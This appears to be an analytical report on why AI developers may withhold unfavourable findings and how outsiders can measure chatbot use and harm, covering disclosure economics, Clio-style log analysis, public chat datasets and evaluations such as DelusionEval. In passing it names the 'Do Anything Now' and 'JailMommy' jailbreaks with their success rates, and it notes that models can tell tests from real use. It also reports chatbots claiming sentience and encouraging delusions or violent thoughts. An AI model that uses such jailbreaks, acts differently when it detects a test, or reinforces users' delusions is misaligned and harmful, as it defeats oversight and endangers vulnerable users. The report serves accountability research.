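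Their model also leaves out an important reason to test, since a company can use a bad result to fix its product. A developer that would retrain an AI model after finding a fault has some incentive to test it whatever the disclosure rule. Discouraging tests is also not always harmful. Using an earlier model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure leads to more investigation than society needs, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

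Liability stops a firm from gaining by selective disclosure only if it is strict, meaning that the firm pays for any harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the disclosure rule then makes no difference, because consumers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. The firm's price reflects whatever it has learned. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, firms take enough care to avoid liability, so consumers bear any remaining harm and the firm can again gain by choosing what to disclose. The result for strict liability depends on compensation making the victim whole, which is hard to imagine after a suicide or a psychotic episode.

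### What a duty to measure would change

Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find, because disclosure could no longer discourage testing. In the safety example, requiring companies to run the test would help even if they didn't have to publish the results. Once outsiders know that every company has run the test, p is 1, and a silent company must be hiding its result. If outsiders draw that conclusion, companies will have to publish, provided that outsiders can check the results and publishing costs nothing.

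A duty to measure covers only the question it specifies. Polinsky and Shavell describe US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. Similarly, a developer that had to measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could say nothing about how often it encourages delusions, and outsiders would not know whether it had measured that. The developer might also choose a test that rarely detects problems. Regulators need to understand the product to set better tests, and they often depend on the company for that understanding.

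A duty to disclose known risks has a different weakness, since someone has to establish what the company knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government can do this at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. They also assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a company has not investigated. An AI developer that has no figure for some harm would have the same difficulty proving that.

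### Which assumptions fit AI developers

It is reasonable to assume that outsiders know a company has basic telemetry. Nobody doubts, for example, that OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT. If OpenAI declined to publish the number, outsiders could rule out ignorance and would have to decide whether the number was bad or OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it secret.

Dye's model fits better when the question is how often a chatbot behaves in some harmful way. To answer it, the developer has to define the behavior, build a classifier to detect it and run that classifier on conversations it still holds. It may not have done so, and it may have agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations. A developer can therefore plausibly say that it has not measured the behavior, even if it has. However, the model assumes that outsiders know p, and they have no good way to estimate how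 likely a developer is to have measured any particular behavior, so they may be far too suspicious of one company and too trusting of another.

Internal evaluations probably fall between these two cases. Outsiders can reasonably expect a leading developer to have tested whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, so silence on that subject would look bad. They have much less reason to expect it to have tested for a harm that few people have thought of.

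Outside review can reduce this uncertainty even if its findings stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers options for public disclosure after outside evaluators have reviewed a developer, from releasing nothing to publishing detailed or ongoing reports. It points out that the public would learn nothing about what the evaluators found from an announcement that a review took place. In Dye's model, the announcement would still be useful because the company could no longer benefit from the possibility that nobody had looked. The public would then hold the company's silence about the findings against it, unless they assumed that findings from such reviews are never published.

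AI developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Conversation logs contain private information, and a precise account of how people get around a safeguard may help others do the same. But a company can use these reasons to justify withholding a bad result, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much harm a particular disclosure would do.

The disclosure models' assumption that companies care only about their current rating fits least well. Smith notes that managers in other industries often release bad news, which these models can't fully explain. The managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. AI developers have similar motives, and some publish unflattering findings, such as Anthropic's account of its AI models breaking into real computer systems. The disclosure models are therefore better at explaining why a company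 can get away with silence than at predicting that it will stay silent.

### When nobody can check the claim

This argument assumes that a company may withhold the truth but cannot lie. Outsiders can check a published test result by rerunning the test on a model available to them, but they cannot check a usage figure without the developer's conversation logs. The figure's accuracy therefore depends on the developer's honesty and its fear of being caught.

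Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* shows that if a company always wants a higher rating, such claims cannot change outsiders' estimate of its safety. If "very safe" earned a better rating than "fairly safe," every company would say "very safe," and outsiders would learn nothing from it.

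Some communication is possible when the two sides partly want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that the better-informed side then reveals only which range the truth falls in. Suppose a company wants outsiders to rate its product 0.1 above its true score, but no higher, because a bigger exaggeration would hurt its credibility later. In the standard version of the model, where scores run from 0 to 1, the company can convey at most whether its score is above or below 0.3. Outsiders rate the lower group at 0.15 and the upper group at 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If companies wanted ratings 0.25 or more above their true scores, they could convey nothing.

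Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty when buyers cannot verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. Buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. Such a warranty would be hard to write for a chatbot's effect on its users, because it is often unclear whether the chatbot caused the harm, and the developer may hold the logs that might show whether it did.

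## How companies turn conversations into published usage reports

Most of what the public knows about chatbot use at scale comes from reports that developers compile from their own conversation logs. Staff can't read a million chats, so a language model reads each one and answers set questions about it, and other software groups and counts the answers. The company decides whose chats to include, what to ask and which totals to publish. Anthropic has described its system in enough detail to show how each of those decisions affects the result.

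### How Clio works

Anthropic called the system Clio until August 2026, when it renamed it Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced the system with a study of one million randomly chosen conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. The study excluded business plans and API traffic, so its results cover none of the products that operators build on the API. Sampling conversations at random also gives someone who opens 50 chats a week 50 times the weight of someone who opens one. Compared with a count of people, this makes harms that fall on a few heavy users look more common and harms that many light users each meet once look rarer.

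Claude then answers the questions about each conversation that require judgment. The software can compute other answers directly, such as the number of turns. For the main results, the question was what task the user had asked the model to perform, which doesn't cover the quality of the reply. If a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine and Claude gives dangerous advice, the conversation is grouped with thousands of harmless ones about medication. To count the dangerous answers, someone at Anthropic would have to write a different question.

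The questions used to analyze conversations also need careful wording. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), outside researchers in an Anthropic pilot wrote their own questions to analyze 249,834 Claude conversations. They revised their definitions until the model labeled every conversation in their test sample correctly. Its labels could still be wrong for other conversations, because the researchers used that same sample to revise the definitions.

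Next, the software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into groups with a method called k-means. The analyst has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, an unusual use of Claude gets lumped in with a more common one. Claude then reads some conversations from each group and writes a title and summary that leave out private details.

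Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private information. Some minimum size is necessary because a group of one would describe a single person, but it also hides rare behavior. If one chat in 10,000 encourages a delusion, a sample of a million will contain about 100 of them. Clio could put those 100 in a group large enough to keep if analysts asked about delusions, but if they asked about topics, it would spread the chats across groups about religion, physics, health and money, and no analyst would see a group about delusions.

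Clio arranges the surviving groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Anthropic's analysts can browse the whole hierarchy, while Tamkin and colleagues published the ten largest broad categories and a selection of narrow ones. Web and mobile app development was the largest broad category, with just over 10% of conversations, and the narrow ones included dream interpretation and running Dungeons & Dragons games. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers face competitive pressure not to release usage data even when releasing it would serve the public.

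### How far to trust the totals

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages from a known set of topics, then checked whether Clio could recover those topics. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good enough for a list of common uses, although real conversations probably change subject more than ones written to fit a topic.

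A classifier's general validation is much weaker support for a figure on a rare harm. If a behavior occurs in one chat in 1,000, a classifier might catch every case but also wrongly flag 1% of the other chats. In 100,000 chats, it would flag 100 real cases and 999 false ones, so the published rate would be about 11 times the true rate. A stricter classifier might miss most of the real cases and make the published rate far too low. Any prevalence figure for a rare behavior therefore needs its own validation.

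Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) reports a privacy test on 5,000 real Claude conversations. Private information decreased as the data moved through the system, and the audit found none in the final groups. The paper defines private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. It offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the methods that provide one are hard to apply to free text, and it acknowledges that the system might miss some private details. Still, the result undercuts privacy as a reason to publish nothing, because a company can release totals without releasing any chats.

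Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analyzing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or under $500 for a million. In Dye's model, a company can hide a bad result because outsiders think it may never have looked. At these prices, cost is a weak reason for a large developer not to look, though writing and checking a good question still takes staff time.

Clio also partly answers the objection that monitoring software can find only what people have designed it to detect. In September 2024 it exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, although none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Clio's ratings of which groups of chats were worrying broadly agreed with those of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, with a correlation of 0.71. Anthropic published examples of where the two disagreed, which is how outsiders know that the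 classifiers sometimes missed prohibited content when a user asked for a translation and sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés.

### Three companies' reports

Anthropic now uses this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work. OpenAI published a large study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, in September 2025, and Microsoft has studied its Copilot assistant. *Where can AI be used* (2026) compares the three companies' methods. Each company had a language model match conversations to O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in their jobs, but at different levels of detail.

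| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI's ChatGPT study | Microsoft's Copilot studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1 million chats and 1 million API transcripts (August 2025 sample) | About 1 million conversations | About 200,000 conversations (2025); 105,000 from workplace users (2026) |
| Left out | Chats on business plans (August 2025); non-work chats (first edition) | Business, education and API use; under-18s; logged-out users; deleted or banned accounts; people who opted out of training | Data that must stay in the EU; educational institutions (2026) |
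| Classifier | Claude, matching chats to specific job tasks | GPT-5 mini, matching chats to broader work activities | GPT-4o, matching chats to broader work activities (2025) |
| Main finding | Coding dominates; the ten most common tasks make up 24% of chats (January 2026) | More than 70% of use has nothing to do with work | AI applies best to communication, mathematics and office work (2025) |

Readers often compare these findings directly. Fortune (2025), for example, set programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages against 36% for Claude. Much of the gap is probably real, since Claude is popular with programmers, but OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations. forklightning, a newsletter by one of the ChatGPT study's authors, calls the classification of messages "an art rather than a science". It explains that a single message often lacks context, but that some people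 keep one endless conversation that jumps between subjects.

Anthropic's first Economic Index, in February 2025, also changed which conversations its percentages were based on. Deep Ganguli, who led the company's societal impacts team, told Axios (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025) that it had started with about a million conversations and kept only those about work. If 20 of every 100 chats involve code and 50 have nothing to do with work, removing those 50 doubles coding's share from 20% to 40%. The filter may have had a similar effect in the Index, where computing and mathematical work made up 37.2%, compared with 15% to 25% for coding in the unfiltered Clio study. The categories differ, so the filter may not explain all of the increase.

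The exclusions matter more for anyone worried about harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI dropped messages from people under 18 and from deleted or banned accounts. It had good reasons, since researchers normally need special permission to study children and OpenAI may no longer be entitled to use messages from deleted accounts. But many complaints about chatbots concern teenagers, and banned accounts presumably contain some of the worst misuse. A study that leaves out both can describe ordinary adult use well and still be a poor guide to how often chatbots cause harm or are misused. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, adds that OpenAI's researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

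Microsoft's choices bias its results in another direction. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on 15,000 conversations a day, over one week in February 2026, from workplace users of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat. Its comparison of banking, manufacturing and consulting uses chats from five to 11 companies in each industry, all with heavy and sustained use of Copilot, which would exclude any company that bought Copilot and found it useless.

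The choice of categories can determine a headline figure. In June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, and IANS's *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible outcomes* (2026) led with the result. The "tangible outputs" included explanations as well as documents, apps and scripts. A chatbot that answers a question has nearly always produced an explanation, so the 93% figure is very little evidence of whether the answers were good.

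The companies have published more over time. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude label conversations as work, education or personal, which let it report by June that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Anthropic has also begun to survey users because, it says, it could not see Claude's effects after a session ended. OpenAI lets anyone download data behind its published analyses from its Signals site, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) added a breakdown by country. Google followed in July 2026 with a study of 15 million conversations. *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes that study as the largest of its kind.

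These reports are more useful to economists than to safety researchers. A database of job tasks has no entry for a conversation about suicide, and the category "seeking advice" doesn't distinguish sound advice from disastrous advice. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company studies mostly describe whole populations and miss how one person's relationship with a chatbot changes over months. Outsiders also can't use the downloadable data to investigate new questions, because the companies release totals and keep the conversations.

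### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, published the AI Observatory, an independent check that combines seven existing datasets of conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel told Guo, referring to the companies' own reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

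The researchers applied Anthropic's work filter to their collection and found that roughly half of the conversations had nothing to do with work, according to *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), on the personal blog Ready Thoughts. A report limited to work would leave those conversations out. The blog also lists large differences in how often sensitive subjects appeared: sexual content in 16.7% of conversations against 2.4%, harassment and hate in 27.5% against 5.66%, adult and illicit topics in 7.9% against 2.1%, and health and relationships in 44.2% against 31.2%.

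Ready Thoughts attributes the lower figure in each pair to Anthropic's published reports. But the researchers ran the filter on their own data, so the lower figures may instead describe the Observatory conversations that passed it. In that case, the difference within each pair would isolate the filter's effect but would not be direct evidence about Claude's users. If the lower figures do come from Anthropic's reports, the difference also reflects every way Claude's users differ from the Observatory's.

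The filter's stated purpose explains the missing half. Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs have good reason to leave out conversations about bedtime stories and breakups, and Ganguli described the filter publicly when the first Index came out. The companies also haven't hidden how much personal use there is. OpenAI's figure for non-work use, over 70%, is well above the Observatory's.

Differences between the groups of users probably explain some of the rest, at least if the lower figures are Anthropic's. One of the seven datasets is WildChat, whose users could chat with OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account if they agreed to make their conversations public. That offer may well attract people who don't want sexual role-play linked to their names. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset available, but warns that it is not representative of ChatGPT's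 users and includes unusually many heavy users. It's hard to believe that more than a quarter of the general public's chats involve harassment or hate, so either these users were unusual or the label was very broad. Results differed again for the volunteers in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of American ChatGPT users. Health was their most common subject, but only one conversation in ten was mainly about it.

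The remaining question is whether the companies disclose selectively. The rate of sexual or hateful chats would hardly change a conclusion about which occupations use Claude, but it could change a reader's view of how people use Claude in general, and journalists and officials often read the reports that way. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent reports by two of the companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content. The Observatory's evidence doesn't show that Anthropic designed its filter to hide such chats, and the economic explanation is more likely. But Anthropic now counts personal conversations, so the filter's purpose is a weaker explanation for its continuing silence about what they contain. Anthropic could run the Observatory's categories on its own logs for a few hundred dollars and publish the result.

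The Observatory also reports on how the models behaved, which company usage reports seldom do. In WildChat, conversations grew longer over time and the models became less likely to say that they were chatbots. A developer could check whether the same is true of its current models across hundreds of millions of users, but the Observatory has to wait for people to donate more conversations.

### What companies hold back and what they publish

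In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, had left OpenAI's economic research team in a dispute over what the team could publish. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham reportedly described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocate. OpenAI denied suppressing unfavorable work and said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

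Outsiders can't settle this from the published papers. Nobody keeps a list of the studies AI developers start, like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials, so nobody can count the ones they abandon. Cunningham, the economist who resigned, had seen the process from inside, so the resignation is better evidence than a rival's suspicion, but it is still only one side of an employment dispute. The ChatGPT study did publish some results that were unhelpful to a company selling coding tools. It reported a low figure for programming, and technical help, the category that includes programming, had the lowest apparent user satisfaction of the seven categories it measured.

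Anthropic disclosed that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. It also admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors involved. To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding depends heavily on Sonnet 5's ability to recognize dangerous biology. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they cannot check that ability against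 the transcripts.

In a 2026 study of disempowerment patterns, Anthropic's researchers searched Claude conversations for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or push the user into actions they would not otherwise have taken. Severe cases were rare, but they were more common when people talked about personal matters such as relationships, which a work filter would remove. Users also tended to rate these conversations higher than others. If a developer treats a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer and trains a model to earn approval, the model could learn to produce more of these exchanges.

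Anthropic had enough severe cases to study, along with ratings for them. An outsider with a few thousand donated chats would struggle to find enough such cases and would rarely have the ratings. Anthropic could measure only the potential for harm, since the logs do not record what users went on to believe or do. The rate it found also depends on where its researchers drew the line between mild and severe. Researchers elsewhere can dispute that line, but they would need Anthropic's permission to recount the cases using a different one.

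## What outsiders can measure without the company's logs

Outsiders without access to a developer's conversation logs can collect conversations of their own, look at traffic that passes through other companies, or test the models directly. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns on technology's effects on people, reports that almost every researcher it has spoken to about measuring AI's effects has run into a shortage of data. It says researchers can get usage totals but not transcripts that follow the same person over weeks or months. The Center has a stake in the argument because it advised the legal team of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT.

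### Public chat collections

The best-known public collection of chatbot conversations comes from researchers who ran the chatbots themselves. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and offered them to anyone who agreed to share their chats. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons, a problem that a developer studying its own traffic does not have.

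Outsiders have used the WildChat dataset to see how a model's behavior changed in use. The share of toxic replies dropped sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the change to a model update that OpenAI released on June 27. They also found that two well-known jailbreaks, "Do Anything Now" and "JailMommy," succeeded 16% and 71% of the time. The overall rate of toxicity in users' messages is less certain, since at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of them but both flagged only 3.7%.

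LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is similar in size to WildChat, comes from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers. It covers 25 models, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it includes little information about the users. People who visit a site to judge models may well ask harder or stranger questions than they would at work. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both collections, found clusters particular to each: chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and, in WildChat, requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

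Researchers needed a company's private logs to show how unusual WildChat's users are. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. Even occasional WildChat users looked more like Copilot's heaviest users than its occasional ones. Many of the later WildChat prompts also follow identical templates, so software probably sent them. Copilot's users aren't typical either, since about half or more of their requests were simple lookups like those people type into a search engine. Microsoft can't release the Copilot conversations, so outsiders can check only the WildChat half of the comparison.

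These biases matter less for some questions than for others. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, used WildChat to redo the studies in which Anthropic and OpenAI matched conversations to jobs. They classed 47% of the English chats as work-related, close to OpenAI's figure for June 2024. Like Anthropic, they found heavy use in computing and the arts and surprisingly little in law. These results give the companies' reports some independent support. But Anthropic estimated that 4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, while Somerstep and colleagues found 0.4%. They had far fewer conversations and could have missed rare tasks, even though they lowered their threshold to compensate.

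### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used WildChat to study how often the model fails the user, which the companies' usage reports rarely cover. They were particularly interested in failures that the user gives no sign of noticing, such as a wrong answer that the user accepts.

The researchers took WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. They gave most of the judging to language models because assessing a single conversation could require debugging code or researching an obscure subject. Three models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, without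 the conversation itself, and decided whether the exchange had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure.

By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway," the user leaves abruptly without explanation. Two other patterns were nearly as important. In the "silent mismatch," the chatbot answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant. In the "confidence trap," the chatbot is wrong but sounds certain, and the user believes it.

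A developer that relied on complaints would miss most of these failures too, even though it holds the logs. It would also get a skewed picture of the rest, because visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that an answer is wrong and are inclined to say so. Someone who gets a plausible but false answer about history may never find out that it is false.

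The 79% figure needs some care, though, because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. A user who leaves after one answer may also have got what they wanted, and a model working from a list of tags can't always distinguish satisfaction from disappointment.

The evidence that the labels are accurate is also weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both read the same tag reports, but on 86% when each read the conversations. Two models can also agree on a wrong label. Potts and Sudhof reviewed some conversations themselves while developing the method, but nobody checked the 100,000 labels by hand. Both work for Bigspin AI and recommend their categories for monitoring AI products, so they have some interest in showing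 that ordinary monitoring falls short.

All of these conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much worse. To update the result, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-question chats and had four newer models answer the same questions. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. One problem became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave users more than they had asked for in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for the original models. Some of the overall improvement may not be real, because the judge was no more capable than the newest models it was judging and could have missed their subtler mistakes. The rerun also couldn't test long conversations, since nobody knows how the original users would have replied to the new answers. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that only a continuing supply of new conversations could show whether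 the pattern persists, and that outside researchers will struggle to get one.

### Conversations that people donate or sell

In data donation, users give researchers copies of their own conversations. Unlike those in WildChat, these conversations took place in the products people normally use. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used a panel run by Measure Protocol, a company that pays volunteers for their data. The panel supplied the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans from July to October 2025, which contained more than 1.1 million prompts, or about 420 per person.

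Wang and colleagues searched more than 84,000 conversations about money and health for signs that users were struggling, such as asking the same thing repeatedly. Long answers were not always harder to follow. Users repeated themselves less when short answers had a more varied vocabulary, but this difference shrank as answers grew longer. Repeated questions are only an indirect sign of confusion, and people who don't realize they have misunderstood won't ask again.

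The panel leaves out people unwilling to sell their chat history, who may include many of those with the most sensitive conversations. Nearly all the conversations about money and health came from ChatGPT, so the panel is much less informative about Gemini. The researchers restricted access to the conversations to protect the volunteers, which also makes the results harder for others to check.

Other researchers recruit people who say a chatbot has harmed them and study their chat logs, which contain details that totals sorted by topic omit. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of them recruited through a support group. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third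 of cases. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest.

But these figures can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers kept only logs that contained signs of delusion. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has the same limitation. It draws on 185 first- and second-hand reports, 102 of them rated as involving delusions. The original accounts also remain private; outsiders who collect intimate material face the same privacy problem as the companies.

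### How rare a harm a sample can rule out

Suppose researchers study 5,000 ChatGPT users chosen completely at random and none of them has a conversation in which the chatbot encourages a delusion. The true prevalence could still be above zero. If a share p of all users have such conversations, the chance that a random sample of n users includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

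(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 5,000 users, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 720,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, or 12,000 people, researchers would need about 300,000 randomly chosen users and a way to detect every case. A developer could draw a sample of that size from the conversations it holds.

Donated samples aren't random, so the real uncertainty is larger. If people with delusions were a third as likely as other users to donate, the limit for the same 5,000 users would triple to 0.18%, or 2.16 million people. If none of them would ever donate, no sample of donors, however large, could set a limit on how common the harm is. Affected people might instead be more willing to share their logs, as in the support group, and then the sample would make the harm look more common than it is. Researchers usually can't tell the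 direction of the bias without information about the people who declined.

### Traffic through intermediaries

OpenRouter passes requests from its customers' software to more than 300 AI models from over 60 providers. It can measure how much its customers use open-weight models, which the developers of those models cannot do. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed OpenRouter records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. Roleplay was far more popular than one would expect from studies that focus on work.

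The dataset is large but contains almost nothing about how the models behaved. The researchers had only telemetry, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, and never saw the text. To identify what prompts were about, they relied on labels that OpenRouter's software had given to about 0.25% of them, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each. OpenRouter takes these prompts only from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount.

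The percentages are also based on tokens, so one program that processes long documents can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly never use OpenRouter, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models to save money. Researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z wrote the study, so it is another case of a company deciding what to publish from records that outsiders can't inspect.

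### Testing the models directly

Anyone with an account can ask a model questions and record its answers. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another model then scored the reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

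Every model tested showed some of these behaviors, but the rates varied widely. GPT-5.4 gave replies in the delusion category 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4o. Longer histories made some results worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. A test of one short question could therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

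These percentages describe what a model does in a situation that the tester has chosen. To find out how many people receive a harmful reply, one also needs to know how many people get into that situation:

share of users harmed = share who reach the situation × chance of a harmful reply there

Suppose outside testers find that a chatbot plays along with a delusion 15% of the time. If one in 1,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users brings it a delusion once, 180,000 people get such a reply, but if one in 100,000 does, the number is 1,800. The test result is consistent with both figures, and the data on how many users bring it delusions is in the developer's logs.

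DelusionEval's results show how much the choice of conversations matters. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had given replies in the delusion category 86% of the time, but when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it did so only about 50% of the time. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so replies chosen for being bad tend to be worse than new ones.

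Researchers who lack real conversations can have a second AI model play the user. This is inexpensive, exposes nobody's private life and can produce as many conversations as they want. According to Moore and colleagues, an earlier test of this kind found that every model it covered reinforced delusions. But the simulated user is only useful if it behaves like a person, which the Center for Humane Technology calls a big, untested assumption. Checking that assumption would require a large set of real conversations, which these researchers don't have. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 that found existing simulated users to be biased and unfaithful. Even a perfect simulation couldn't reveal how many real users are delusional, because the tester decides how many delusional users to simulate.

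AI models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is another reason to prefer real logs. The clues may include an unusually tidy question, an invented company or the lack of any earlier conversation. Replaying real conversations, as DelusionEval does, probably removes some of these clues, though a model might still detect that another model wrote the earlier replies.

### Permission to test

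A developer can also withdraw a tester's access. Terms of service generally forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce things like hate speech, but researchers have to try to bypass a safeguard to test whether it works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

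They describe some researchers choosing milder subjects or withholding findings for fear of losing an account or being sued. This evidence comes mainly from the authors' own circle, and they acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The many published tests suggest that the terms discourage some research without stopping it. But researchers who gave up before starting would leave no record, so it is hard to say how much research is missing.

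Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would avoid suspending these researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the developer could offer an open appeals process.

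Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for such research. OpenAI expanded its existing safe harbor to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although the scope remained unclear. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (January 2026) reported on a broader version from HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws. Companies that join promise not to take legal action over authorized research, and to support researchers if someone else does.

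The HackerOne scheme is voluntary. When it launched, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI chose its own network of testers and decided what to commission from them. Anthropic asked researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. It said that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

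Longpre and others argued that the system for disclosing software vulnerabilities should extend to safety problems in AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 12 places to report such problems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven to 53 questions. Organizations that received a report rarely passed it on, so someone who found a trick that worked on many companies' models had to tell each company separately. A report sent only to a developer also adds to the evidence that only the developer holds.

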